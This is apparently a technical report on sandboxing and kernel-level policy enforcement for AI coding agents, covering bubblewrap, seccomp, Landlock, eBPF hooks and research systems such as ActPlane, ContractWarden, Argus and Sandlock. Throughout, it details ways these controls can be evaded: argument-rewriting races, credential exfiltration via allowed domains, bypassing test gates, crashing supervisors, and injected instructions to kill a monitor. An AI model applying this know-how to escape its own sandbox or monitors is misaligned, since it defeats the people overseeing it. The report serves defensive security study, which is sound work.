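On Linux, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex now rely mainly on bubblewrap. This tool starts a command in separate *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the system, including the files and network. The command can't find a directory that isn't part of that view.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
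| Linux, and WSL2 on Windows | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap with seccomp; Landlock as an older alternative |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Windows itself | No sandbox | OpenAI's own sandbox |
| On by default | No | Yes |

Seatbelt is the sandboxing framework built into macOS. In Claude Code, it limits which files a command can use and blocks most network connections.

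According to Anthropic's documentation, the optional seccomp filter's only purpose is to block Unix sockets. The program at the other end of a socket runs outside the sandbox and may do things that a sandboxed command can't. Access to Docker's socket, for instance, effectively gives a command access to the whole machine. On WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, requests to start Windows programs also go through a Unix socket, so without the filter a sandboxed command can start programs on the Windows host.

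Codex used to rely more on seccomp and Landlock. In November 2025 it used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network, according to Willison (2025) in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*. In its current documentation, *Sandbox*, OpenAI tells Linux users to install bubblewrap. The `use_legacy_landlock` setting switches back to Landlock, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, an unofficial guide. OpenAI writes in its account of building the Windows sandbox that Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt, seccomp or bubblewrap. Vaughan (2026) writes in another article that the Windows sandbox combines processes that have reduced rights with access lists on files.

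Bubblewrap can protect specific files inside a writable directory, which a Landlock layer can't. Claude Code uses this to let commands write to the project but not to `.git/hooks`, shell start-up files or its own settings, because changes to any of these could later cause code to run outside the sandbox. However, bubblewrap needs a type of namespace that Ubuntu 24.04 blocks by default, whereas Landlock needs no namespaces.

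The default settings matter as much as the mechanism. Codex applies its sandbox automatically and asks the user before going beyond it. In Claude Code the user has to turn the sandbox on, and if it can't start, commands run without it unless the user has changed another setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, while its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

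With Claude Code's sandbox on and its other settings unchanged, the planted code in the test run could still open the credentials file, because commands can read almost every file on the computer by default. Sending the file out would be harder, because commands can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each host name against a list of allowed domains. In the ordinary interactive mode, Claude Code would prompt the user to approve the attacker's unfamiliar host. But if the user had already allowed a broad domain such as github.com, the code could try to upload the credentials there without triggering a prompt.

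## Programs inside the kernel that check each operation: eBPF and security hooks

A hook written in eBPF can base a decision on what a process did earlier, which seccomp and Landlock can't do. eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel and attach them to events such as opening a file. The programs can record data at one event and use it at a later one. ActPlane and several other systems for confining agents work this way.

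### From source code to a running hook

eBPF has been part of Linux since version 3.18, released in December 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). A hook written for it goes through five steps:

1. A compiler turns the source code, usually C, into instructions for a simple virtual processor.
2. A privileged process passes these instructions to the kernel with the bpf system call.
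3. The kernel's *verifier* checks the program without running it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, it first looks for faults in the program's structure, such as instructions that can never run. It then simulates every path through the program and tracks what each register contains, so it can reject code that would treat an ordinary number as a memory address.
4. The kernel translates the accepted program into native machine code.
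5. The privileged process attaches the program to a hook, and the kernel runs it every time execution reaches that point.

The verifier is meant to keep a faulty program from crashing or hanging the kernel. It doesn't check the policy, so a security hook that allows everything would pass. It also rejects programs that are too complex. Since Linux 5.2, the limit has been one million inspected instructions, according to the reference site eBPF Docs. The verifier counts an instruction again on each path it inspects, so a short program with many branches can still reach the limit.

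An eBPF program keeps data between runs in *maps*, which are tables of keys and values in kernel memory. Programs at different hooks can share a map, so one that runs when a process opens a file can store information for one that runs when the process connects to a server. Processes outside the kernel can also use maps, for example to supply a list of forbidden paths. They can receive event records through a type of map called a ring buffer.

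Seccomp filters are also BPF programs, but of an older "classic" kind that has no maps. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a container runtime that installs its filter and then calls exec to start the container's program. The filter has to allow that exec, and because it can't count calls, it has to allow every later one as well. Jia and colleagues built a version of seccomp that accepts eBPF programs and can limit a call to a set number of uses.

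### Tracepoints, kernel probes and LSM hooks

What an eBPF program can do about an operation depends on where it attaches.

| Attachment point | Location | Can it stop the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | A fixed point that kernel developers have marked for observation | No, but it can send the process a signal |
| Kernel probe (kprobe) | Almost any function in the kernel | Only on certain functions, by overriding the result |
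| LSM hook | A security checkpoint the kernel reaches before a sensitive operation | Yes, by returning an error |

Sending a kill signal is less reliable than denying a system call, because the kernel acts on the signal only when the call is about to return. Ending the process earlier could leave kernel data locked. In *Signaling from within*, Haesbaert tested this approach for Elastic, whose security product needed a fallback for machines without eBPF support at LSM hooks. An eBPF program sent a kill signal during various system calls, and the process always died. But on all four filesystems tested, unlink still deleted the file, and rename, chmod and truncate also took effect. Ordinary file writes failed on three of the filesystems, which check for a fatal signal before writing, but succeeded on Btrfs. The signal also prevented fork from creating a child process.

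Where the kernel permits it, a kernel probe can supply a return value and make the kernel skip the function it was about to run. According to eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_override_return*, this needs a kernel build option and works only on functions that developers have tagged for error injection. These are generally system calls and security checks, according to *Enforcement*, part of the documentation for Tetragon, a tool that blocks operations this way. A check at the start of openat is exposed to a check-to-use race because the path is still in the calling program's memory, whereas a security check runs after the kernel has found the file.

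LSM hooks are those security checks, and SELinux and AppArmor, two older systems for restricting programs, use them too. An eBPF program at the file_open hook receives the kernel's own record of the file. It returns 0 to allow the operation or an error such as EPERM ("Operation not permitted") to deny it, and the calling program receives the error. If several eBPF programs share a hook, each also receives the previous one's result and can pass a denial along.

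A policy written to deny an operation at an attachment point that can't block it may fail silently. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes a policy language, BPFence, whose compiler rejects any policy that denies events not tied to LSM hooks. The paper classes kernel probes as able only to observe, which is a safe simplification but leaves out the functions that Tetragon can override.

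### Following the agent's process tree

An eBPF hook normally runs for every process on the machine, so it has to work out which ones belong to the agent. It can do this from a few events in a process's life:

| Event | LSM hook, before it happens | Tracepoint, when it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| fork or clone | task_alloc | sched_process_fork |
| exec | bprm_check_security | sched_process_exec |
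| exit | none needed | sched_process_exit |

A rule that forbids a program should run at the bprm_check_security hook, where the kernel can still block the program from starting. Tracking can use the tracepoints because it doesn't need to block anything.

Vigil, an open-source tool described in the Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents*, tracks an agent's processes in a map of process IDs called `watched_pids`. The user names the agent's main program, such as `claude`. When a process starts that program through exec, Vigil adds the process's ID to the map. If a process in the map forks, Vigil adds the child, and it removes each process on exit. If a process in the map calls exec again, Vigil doesn't need to update the map because the process keeps its ID. Matching on names alone would not work, because the agent's children have names like `node`, `python3` and `git`, and so do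 processes started by the user's editor.

A program that needs to act only on the agent can begin with a lookup in such a map and return at once for any other process. This limits the slowdown for other processes but doesn't eliminate it. In one set of tests, a process that only opened, read and closed files ran 8% to 14% slower when eBPF hooks were loaded, even though the hooks weren't tracking it. An administrator can also attach an LSM program to a *cgroup*, a group of processes the kernel manages together, so that it runs only for that group. The return values are then reversed, with 0 meaning deny, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*. Code copied from one setting to the other would therefore do the opposite of what its author intended.

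Linux reuses process numbers, so if the tracker fails to remove a dead process, an unrelated one may later receive its number and be treated as the agent's. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can instead use *task storage* to attach its data to the kernel's own record of the process. The kernel then discards the data along with the process. The monitor keeps one entry for all of a process's threads. A blocking rule would need to do the same, because otherwise one thread could read a secret and another could send it without being blocked.

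### ActPlane's labels

Membership in the agent's process tree takes a single bit of information. ActPlane extends the idea to 64 bits, and gives a set of them to each process, file and network endpoint. Each bit is a *label* that stands for a source named in the policy, such as a program or a secret file. The labels then spread as processes interact:

| Event | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
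| fork | The child receives its parent's labels. |
| exec | The process keeps its labels and gains one if the new program is a named source. |
| read | The process adds the file's labels to its own. |
| write | The file adds the process's labels to its own. |

Adding labels takes one *bitwise OR*, which sets each bit that is set in either of two numbers. It never clears a bit, so labels only accumulate. When a process attempts an operation, the engine can check the process's current labels without searching its history. If L is the process's set of labels, R the labels a rule requires and F the labels it forbids, the rule's label test succeeds when (L AND R) = R and (L AND F) = 0.

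Take the rule "a process that has read the secrets file may not connect out", with the cloud credentials from the earlier test run as the secrets file. In ActPlane's policy language, it would look roughly like this:

```
source AGENT  = exec "claude"
source SECRET = file "/home/ana/.aws/credentials"

rule keep-credentials-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has read the cloud credentials."
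```

In this example, the last bit stands for AGENT and the one before it for SECRET, and the planted code sends the file with the command-line program curl.

| Event | Labels of the process | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's shell forks, and the child becomes Python | 01 | Allowed |
| 2. Python reads the credentials file | 01 OR 10 = 11 | Allowed |
| 3. Python forks, and the child becomes curl | 11 | Allowed |
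| 4. curl calls connect | 11 | Denied |

An LSM hook denies the connection before the kernel opens it. Curl never opened the credentials file, but it inherited the label from Python. Saving a copy in a temporary file wouldn't help the attacker either, because the copy would get the label and pass it to any process that read it.

BPFence can also base a decision on earlier events. In Galletta's main example, a process that has read an SSH key and then connected to port 22 can't start another program. But that policy monitors each process separately, and Galletta assumes that attackers don't split the sequence across processes. An agent's shell routinely splits its work across processes, so a similar policy for the credentials would miss the upload by curl.

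### Rules about the order of events

Labels record where information may have come from, but a rule such as "run tests before committing" depends on the order of events. ActPlane handles such rules with *gates*. In an example Zheng and colleagues give from a real project, a rule kills any attempt by the agent to run `git commit` unless the project's Go tests have passed since the last code edit.

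The gate starts closed, so an attempt to commit matches the rule. It opens when `go test` exits with code 0, meaning the tests passed, and closes again when anything writes to a Go source file. If later edits didn't close it, one successful run would keep it open from then on.

The rule's pattern matches only the program `go` and the word `test`, so an agent could satisfy it by testing one small package. The agent could also avoid the rule by committing with a different Git client, a limit that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

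### Blocking, killing and notifying

ActPlane's "block" response uses an LSM hook, and its "kill" response uses a tracepoint. Killing `git commit` can prevent the commit if the engine sends the signal during exec, because git would then die before running any of its own code. A third response, "notify", lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message.

The kernel program reports only the number of the rule that matched. A process outside the kernel looks up the rule's written reason and passes it to the agent through the harness, so the agent sees "run the tests first" and not just a failed command.

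### Policies that can only become stricter

Agents can add rules while they work, for instance to limit a sub-agent to one directory. ActPlane assigns each process tree a *policy domain*, and the rules for a domain D are

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

A child domain therefore inherits all its parent's rules and can add its own, much as new seccomp filters and Landlock layers can only tighten existing restrictions. A checker inside the kernel rejects any proposed addition that would remove or change an inherited rule. It also stops the agent from creating a label that would satisfy an exception to an inherited rule.

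Only rules loaded before the agent starts count as a security guarantee. Zheng and colleagues treat the rules an agent writes for itself as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes, because a compromised agent could write useless ones.

### ContractWarden's network ban

The credentials rule above fails if Python connects to the attacker's server before reading the file, because there is no later connect call to deny. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks each attempt to send data.

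For every task, ContractWarden gives each protected file or directory one of three settings, which a person confirms beforehand. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no_egress" lets a process use the file but bans it from the network afterwards. Each process or file x has the state

S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩

where L(x) has one bit for each of up to 64 tasks and E(x) is 1 if the network ban applies. When state passes from one object to another, ContractWarden combines both parts with OR:

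⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ OR L₂, E₁ OR E₂⟩

In the test run, opening the credentials file would set Python's E to 1. LSM hooks would then block it from creating a new internet socket, connecting an existing one, or sending data over an open connection. Programs can also send data through a socket with the ordinary write call, so ContractWarden checks whether file writes go to sockets. In 30 repetitions of a test with an open connection, the process could send data before it read the restricted file but not afterwards.

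Besides files and forks, the state spreads through Unix sockets and pipes, which carry one program's output to another. Protected files need checks on more than opening, so separate hooks handle creating, truncating, renaming and deleting them. ContractWarden identifies an existing file by its device and inode, the kernel's internal record of a file, so renaming the file or linking to it doesn't evade the rule.

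ContractWarden also prevents the agent's code from running before its rules are in place. Its launcher creates the child process but makes it wait. A privileged daemon then installs the policy, attaches the task's state to that process and reads it back to check it. The launcher lets the child call exec only after these steps succeed, so if any step fails, the program never starts.

The two systems suit different jobs:

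| | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| What the 64 bits stand for | Sources named in the policy | Tasks |
| Rules about the order of commands | Yes | No |
| Outgoing network checks | On connecting | On creating a socket, connecting and sending |
| Exceptions for chosen destinations | Yes | No |
| Who can lift a restriction already acquired | The author of the rule | Nobody within the task |

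### Over-tainting

Both systems track whole files and processes, not individual bytes, so a label means only that information may have reached an object. If Python reads the credentials and then writes a test report, the report gets the label even if it contains no secrets. Labels can build up this way until the systems block legitimate work, which is called *over-tainting*.

An agent is especially prone to this because so much data passes through the harness. Suppose the harness runs as part of a ContractWarden task and reads a command's output through a pipe. If that command has opened a no_egress file, the ban then applies to the harness too, and it can no longer contact a model on a remote server. ActPlane's rule could make an exception for the model provider's address, but the agent could then send the secret there too.

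How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Agent-Warden labels a parent process when a labeled child exits, even if no data passed between them, to keep track of short-lived helpers. It only records events, so an unnecessary label makes the record less precise but breaks nothing. ContractWarden blocks operations, and it doesn't change the parent's state when a restricted child exits.

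*AgentLoupe* (2026), another monitoring system, limits the spread by starting a new chain of labels with each independent prompt to the model. A blocking system could not safely do the same, because the model may still have a secret in its conversation from an earlier prompt, and the kernel cannot detect this.

In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess to shed inherited labels, which seems to contradict the principle that a child process receives its parent's labels at fork. If the agent could shed the SECRET label this way, the credentials rule would be useless. ContractWarden has no way to lift the ban during a task, and Cui and colleagues argue that only a trusted mechanism outside the task should be able to lift it.

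### Privileges, kernel support and program limits

Any process can restrict itself with Landlock, but only a privileged one can attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020). ActPlane's loader needs root or two administrative privileges, and then runs the agent as an ordinary user. An agent that kept those privileges might be able to detach the hooks. Loaded programs have so much power that some administrators want to control which ones the kernel accepts. The Linux kernel documentation describes a security module called Hornet that checks the programs' signatures.

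The kernel must also support these hooks and have them enabled. Vigil requires Linux 5.7 or later and ActPlane requires 5.8 or later, and eBPF must be on the list of active security modules. If it isn't, ActPlane still runs, but its rules can only send a notification or kill the process, according to Zheng and colleagues. A rule meant to prevent a deletion could then only respond to it. The Vector Institute tells users to add `lsm=bpf` to the kernel's boot settings. That setting replaces the whole list, so an administrator who also wants Landlock or AppArmor has to include them in it.

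Because these programs must be small and predictable, they have fixed limits. ActPlane handles up to 128 rules at once, which is enough for the 66 policies in the largest project its developers studied. ContractWarden checks at most 32 levels of parent directories to see whether a new file is inside a protected directory, so the rule doesn't cover files nested more deeply than that.

An eBPF program can compare a path, a port or a label with a stored value, but it can't read the user's request and judge whether an upload is part of the task. A proposed specification for securing agents, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), therefore doesn't accept kernel monitoring alone as sufficient. ActPlane and BPFence can both detect when a combination of actions breaks a policy if someone has specified that combination in advance, so AARM's claim that kernel monitoring can't do this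 is too strong. Judging an unforeseen action against the user's request takes a program outside the kernel. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Argus that compares an agent's system calls with the user's task and holds an offending operation before it completes.

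## Pausing a system call while a supervisor decides

A hook needs a supervisor outside the kernel to look up a host name, ask the user or consult a language model, and the system call has to wait for the supervisor's answer. Linux provides two ways to make a call wait, ptrace and seccomp's user notification, and Argus builds a third from eBPF and signals. The wait creates a security problem because the program may be able to change the call's arguments after the supervisor has checked them.

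### ptrace, the older method

Linux debuggers control other processes through an interface called ptrace. A seccomp filter can return an action that makes the kernel stop the calling thread and notify its *tracer*, the process that controls it through ptrace. The tracer can read the thread's memory and then let the call run, change it to a different call, or set the call's number to -1, which makes the kernel skip the call and return a value the tracer chooses. If there is no tracer, the call fails.

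Sandboxed code shouldn't be able to become a tracer, because a tracer can change another process's system calls. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that the kernel doesn't rerun the filter after a tracer changes a call, so code that could trace another process could turn a permitted call into a forbidden one. The Linux man-pages limit this warning to kernels before version 4.8.

### How user notification works

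The newer method has been in Linux since version 5.0. In the earlier test run, planted Python code opened the user's cloud credentials. According to the manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, a supervisor would handle that call like this:

1. Before the agent's command starts, the child process installs a seccomp filter with a flag that makes the kernel return a *listening descriptor*. The child passes this descriptor to the supervisor, for example over a Unix socket.
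2. Python calls openat. The filter returns the "pause" action, and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without performing the call.
3. The supervisor reads a notification from the descriptor. It contains the call's number and raw arguments, the thread's ID, and a unique ID for the notification.
4. The path argument is only a memory address, so the supervisor opens `/proc/<thread ID>/mem`, a file that gives access to the thread's memory. It checks with the kernel that the notification ID is still valid, meaning that the thread exists and is still waiting, and then reads the path.
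5. The supervisor checks the ID again before it uses what it has read.
6. The supervisor replies, and the thread wakes up.

The check in step 4 is needed because the thread might have died and Linux might have given its number to another process, whose memory the supervisor would then read by mistake. A signal can also abort the waiting call, and the program may then reuse the memory that held the path. Without the check in step 5, the supervisor could act on the new contents as if they were the path.

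Notifications from child processes arrive on the same descriptor, so one supervisor can cover the agent's whole process tree. In Sandlock, the agent sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, the child waits before exec until the supervisor is ready, so no untrusted code can run before supervision begins.

The supervisor can reply in three ways, and the manual page's example program, which supervises directory creation, uses all three. If the path starts with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the directory itself and reports success to the waiting process. If the path starts with `./`, the supervisor tells the kernel to continue with the original call. For any other path, the supervisor returns the error "Operation not supported". Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor can also open a file itself and place the resulting descriptor in the waiting process.

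### The check-to-use race

The "continue" reply is unsafe for a security decision, because the kernel then reads the path from the program's memory for itself. Only the calling thread is asleep, and another thread of the same program can change that memory:

| Step | What happens | Path in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A calls openat and goes to sleep | `/home/ana/project/data.txt` |
| 2 | The supervisor reads the path and approves it | `/home/ana/project/data.txt` |
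| 3 | Thread B overwrites the path | `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` |
| 4 | The supervisor replies "continue" | `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` |
| 5 | The kernel reads the path and opens the file | `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` |

Checking the notification ID doesn't help, because thread A is still waiting. Reading the path again doesn't help either, since thread B can change it after the last reading. The kernel documentation advises supervisors to copy all arguments into their own memory before deciding. The supervisor then judges a consistent copy, but the kernel still reads the path from the original memory, where thread B can change it.

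The race affects any argument that the program passes by address, including the path in openat, the command-line arguments in execve and the destination in connect. A plain number, such as the type of socket to create, goes to the kernel in a register, which other threads can't overwrite.

The manual page therefore states that user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions". It allows "continue" only where another mechanism would stop the call if its arguments changed. The Landlock policy given earlier for running tests would block a changed call from opening the credentials file. Landlock checks the file the kernel finds, so thread B's substitution would fail with "Permission denied".

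### Sandlock: acting on the supervisor's own copy

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to leave as little as possible to the supervisor. Landlock and an ordinary seccomp filter enforce every rule that is known before the command starts, such as which directories it may read. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on the running program. Sandlock refuses any operation that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can check without a race.

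Suppose the policy allows connections only to certain hosts, and a program calls connect:

1. The supervisor duplicates the program's socket into its own process, using a call named pidfd_getfd. Both processes now have a handle to the same socket.
2. It reads the destination address from the program's memory once, with a validity check before and after.
3. It compares its copy with the list of allowed addresses. Sandlock looks up the allowed host names once, at the start, so an attacker can't redirect an allowed name later by changing its DNS record.
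4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor calls connect itself, with its own copy of the address.
5. It replies with the result. The program's original call never continues.

A second thread can still overwrite the address in the program's memory, but nothing reads it again. Sandlock handles outgoing messages the same way, including any contents the program passes by pointer.

This method depends more on the supervisor's code being correct. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, so the program's Landlock rules don't apply to connections the supervisor makes, and a mistake in the supervisor's own check would give the program access directly. It is also awkward for the supervisor to perform calls that may wait a long time, such as the manual page's example of accept, which waits for an incoming connection. If a signal interrupts the program's call, the kernel doesn't notify the supervisor,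 which may go on waiting and hold a port that the program tries to reuse.

A harness can also give Sandlock a function, called policy_fn, that receives selected events and can refuse a call or tighten the policy. The events don't include file paths, but the function can still forbid a path by changing the policy for the rest of the run. It therefore never has to base a decision on a path that might change.

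Exec needs different treatment, because the supervisor can't replace another process's program on its behalf. The original call has to continue, and the kernel will read its arguments from memory. Sandlock therefore stops everything that could change them:

1. It lists the other threads of the process, and any other process that shares its memory.
2. It stops them all through ptrace.
3. It reads the arguments and passes them to policy_fn.
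4. If the function approves, Sandlock lets the exec continue.

A process created at the wrong moment could be missing from the list, so Sandlock also traces fork and clone and registers each new process before it can run any code. Some machines restrict ptrace, for example through the Linux security module Yama. If such a restriction prevents Sandlock from stopping the other threads and processes, Sandlock refuses the exec with a permission error.

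Wang and Zheng use the arguments to recognise a change of phase. For example, `policy_fn` can withdraw network access when the test runner starts, because the installation that needed it is over. Even with this protection, they don't rely on the arguments to contain hostile code, because a rule against `curl` fails if the attacker renames the program or writes another that does the same job.

Sandlock passed all ten of its developers' checks on what it allows and denies. None of the checks had a second thread rewrite an argument while the supervisor was deciding, so the argument that Sandlock is safe from this race is based on its design.

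### Argus: stopping the process and restarting the call

Kashyap and colleagues avoid the race by deciding at LSM hooks. By the time the kernel reaches one of these hooks, it has copied the network address out of the program's memory or found the file. An eBPF program can't wait for an answer from outside the kernel, though, so Argus makes the system call fail temporarily and start again. If the planted code tries to connect to the attacker's server, the steps are:

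1. The kernel copies the address and reaches the hook for connect. Argus's eBPF program looks the address up in a map of permitted destinations. If it were there, the call would go ahead at once.
2. The address isn't there, so the program sends a request to Argus's *daemon*, a background process that acts as the supervisor.
3. The eBPF program sends the process a stop signal, which halts all its threads, and returns a special error code that makes the kernel abandon the call and restart it later.
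4. The daemon decides whether the connection fits the user's task.
5. If it does, the daemon records its permission in a map and wakes the process. The kernel restarts connect from the beginning, and this time the hook finds the permission.
6. If it doesn't, the daemon kills the process and its descendants. The agent's main process survives and can try another approach.

A signal alone could arrive too late to block the call, as in Haesbaert's tests. Here the hook also returns an error, so the call has no effect even though the process stops a moment later.

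When the call restarts, the kernel copies the address from memory again, and another process that shares the memory could have changed it by then. But the hook also runs again and checks the new address. A lasting permission applies to only one address or file, so it wouldn't cover a substitute. When its language model makes the decision, Argus issues a single-use permission for the request it held. This is safe as long as the permission specifies the target as well as the process.

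Argus allows signals within the process tree, so another of the agent's processes could wake the stopped one early. This would not get the call past the hook, because it would restart without permission and stop there again.

Argus holds operations that can affect something outside the agent's work, such as sending data over the network, changing files outside the project, or deleting files that existed before the session. It doesn't hold file reads or process creation, which the daemon evaluates afterward. In the test run, the planted code could therefore read the credentials, but Argus would hold its attempt to send them.

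### Is AgentBouncer exposed to the race?

AgentBouncer uses user notification, but Joos and Pradel don't mention the race or explain how an approved call goes ahead. If AgentBouncer lets the kernel continue the call, it is exposed to the race. Its language-model judge takes 3.3 seconds on average to decide, which would give a second thread ample time to change a path.

The network rule could fail in the same way. AgentBouncer allows connections only within the machine or to its own proxy, which inspects each web request. An attacker could call connect with the proxy's address and then replace it with a remote server's address. The attacker would have much less time to do this because the decision follows a simple rule, but they could keep trying.

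AgentBouncer may work differently. It needs Linux 5.14, which added a way for a supervisor to hand over an opened file and reply in a single step. This would be useful to a supervisor that opened files itself, as Sandlock makes connections itself. But Joos and Pradel don't explain the requirement. They also report no attack that tries to exploit the race, so the low attack success rates in their evaluation are not evidence that AgentBouncer is safe from it.

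Joos and Pradel do discuss a slower version of the problem. AgentBouncer reuses its judge's decisions for the rest of the run, so if an attacker overwrites a script that the judge has already allowed, the new version can run without another decision. They argue that the new script still has to open files or connect to servers to do any harm, and that AgentBouncer checks those calls too. This defence is reasonable if those checks aren't open to the faster race.

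### A supervisor for Landlock

Linux still has no kernel interface designed for sandboxes that ask for approval while a program runs, according to Tingmao Wang (2026), a Landlock contributor at Microsoft (not the Wang who developed Sandlock). He proposed one in *Landlock supervise* (2025). A supervisor would learn of an access that Landlock was about to deny, and could change the policy before the request continued. For instance, a code editor could ask the user about a file when a program needed it.

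*[RFC] Landlock* (2026), Wang's later request for comments, divides the work into three stages: an option that makes Landlock report fewer denials, rules that can change while a program runs, and notifications to a supervisor. Only the first has reached the kernel, in Linux 7.2. In the meantime, Wang has written a library called libturnstile that does a similar job with user notification.

### When the supervisor fails

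A supervisor can crash, answer too late or receive more requests than it can handle. A system *fails closed* if an operation that nobody has approved doesn't happen in any of these cases. User notification and Argus respond as follows:

| Failure | User notification | Argus |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor exits | Later calls that need it fail with "Function not implemented" | Processes that are waiting stay stopped |
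| The answer is late | The thread sleeps until a reply or a signal arrives | Argus kills the process after a fixed time |
| Too many requests arrive | Each waiting call keeps its thread asleep | If the event buffer is full, the hook denies the operation |

The manual page doesn't cover calls that are already waiting when the supervisor exits. Wang and Zheng don't discuss what happens if Sandlock's supervisor crashes, but the kernel would still enforce Sandlock's Landlock rules and fixed seccomp denials, and only the calls that needed the supervisor would fail.

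For a system like Argus to fail closed, its hooks must also stay attached after the daemon exits. The kernel normally detaches an eBPF program when the process that loaded it exits, unless that process has *pinned* the attachment. Without pinning, a daemon crash would leave the waiting processes stopped but let every other process run unchecked.

An attacker may try to cause the crash. Argus's daemon runs under a separate user account, outside the agent's process tree, and an LSM hook blocks any signal from the agent's processes to a process outside the tree. Kashyap and colleagues tested this with hidden instructions telling the agent to find and kill the daemon. They ran 15 scenarios with each of four models, and no run disabled the daemon.

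User notification has no built-in time limit, so a supervisor that consults a slow service has to set a deadline and return an error when it expires. Signals can also keep a slow decision from ever taking effect. If a timer signals a program every second, each signal can abort the waiting call. The kernel then restarts the call and sends the supervisor a new notification, and a reply to the old one fails. A filter can avoid this with a flag that makes the thread ignore all but fatal signals once the supervisor has received the notification.

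An attacker needs many threads to flood a supervisor that uses user notification, because each call puts its thread to sleep while it waits for a decision. Sandlock limits the number of processes a command can create but doesn't count threads, so its limit wouldn't prevent this. The flood would create a long queue, but no call in it would go ahead without approval.

A flood can do slightly more against Argus. Records of file reads go through the same buffer as requests for approval, and the kernel drops these records when the buffer is full, so the daemon never judges those reads. But the eBPF programs mark any process that has read a sensitive file, without using the buffer, so a later attempt to send data to an address that the user's task doesn't cover would still need approval.

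Each of these cases slows or stops the agent's work. An attacker who can't get an operation approved may still be able to keep the agent from finishing its task. Kashyap and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope.

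## Deciding which operations to deny

A hook needs a policy that specifies which operations to refuse. A coding agent's work varies far more than a web server's, and an operation that one task requires can be harmful in another. Joos and Pradel give the example of adding a line to `~/.bashrc`, a script that runs when the user opens a shell. An agent has to do this to add a directory to the user's search path. It has no reason to do it while updating a README, and an attacker could use the same write to run code later.

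### Why fixed rules fit open-ended work badly

Zheng and colleagues studied the rules that software projects already give their agents. Many projects keep these in a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness passes to the model. The researchers collected 84 such files from 64 popular repositories and used language models to split them into 2,116 statements and label each one. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100.

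Of these statements, 1,361 (64%) were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project. The policies differ in what a program would have to observe to enforce them:

| What enforcement has to observe | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or writing | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
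| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single operation | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several operations and how they relate | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The system can therefore observe violations of 83% of the policies. ActPlane's hooks can enforce only the last two groups, 607 policies in all, because they don't inspect file contents.

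Most observable policies can't become rules without context from outside their own text. Of 1,127 observable policies, 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs the full test suite. Another 9.4% depended on the current task, as with a ban on updating dependencies without approval. The total needing outside context was 73.6%, and it was 95% among policies about several operations.

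This is good evidence against using one set of rules for every project, but weaker evidence against fixed rules in general, because a project's test command seldom changes, so someone could write its rule once. Only the 9.4% have to wait until the task is known.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed profile lowers agents' success rates. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Under the strictest profile, an agent had no administrator rights, could write to only a few directories and could reach little beyond 205 listed internet domains. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the profile forbids.

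The fixed profile only slightly reduced the agents' success on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On another 32 tasks, that solution no longer worked but the task was still possible, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Davidovich and colleagues measured only this loss of success and didn't test whether the profile stops attacks.

### Four sources of policy

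The systems in this report get their policies from four sources:

| Source | Example | Who or what sets the limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile | The Landlock policy for running tests | An administrator, before any task | It can't adapt to the task |
| The agent's own rules | ActPlane | The agent, while it works | An attacker's text can influence the rules |
| An authorised contract | ContractWarden | A person, before each task | The person may choose badly |
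| The user's request | Argus | A model and ordinary code, from the user's words | The request seldom names everything the task needs |

An agent has usually read the repository, so it can find the right test command itself. Zheng and colleagues had a Codex agent translate all 607 enforceable policies into ActPlane rules to test whether a model could write them. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. But a rule that compiles can still be too broad or too narrow. ActPlane also guarantees only the rules loaded before the agent starts.

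A separate agent can write those earlier rules from the user's task. Zheng and colleagues tried this on 361 workplace tasks from a safety benchmark. The agent doing the tasks behaved unsafely in 106 of them without ActPlane and in 28 with it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The benchmark suits this method because the tasks lead to the unsafe action, and the rule-writing agent could often find that action in the task description. An attack hidden in a repository would not appear there.

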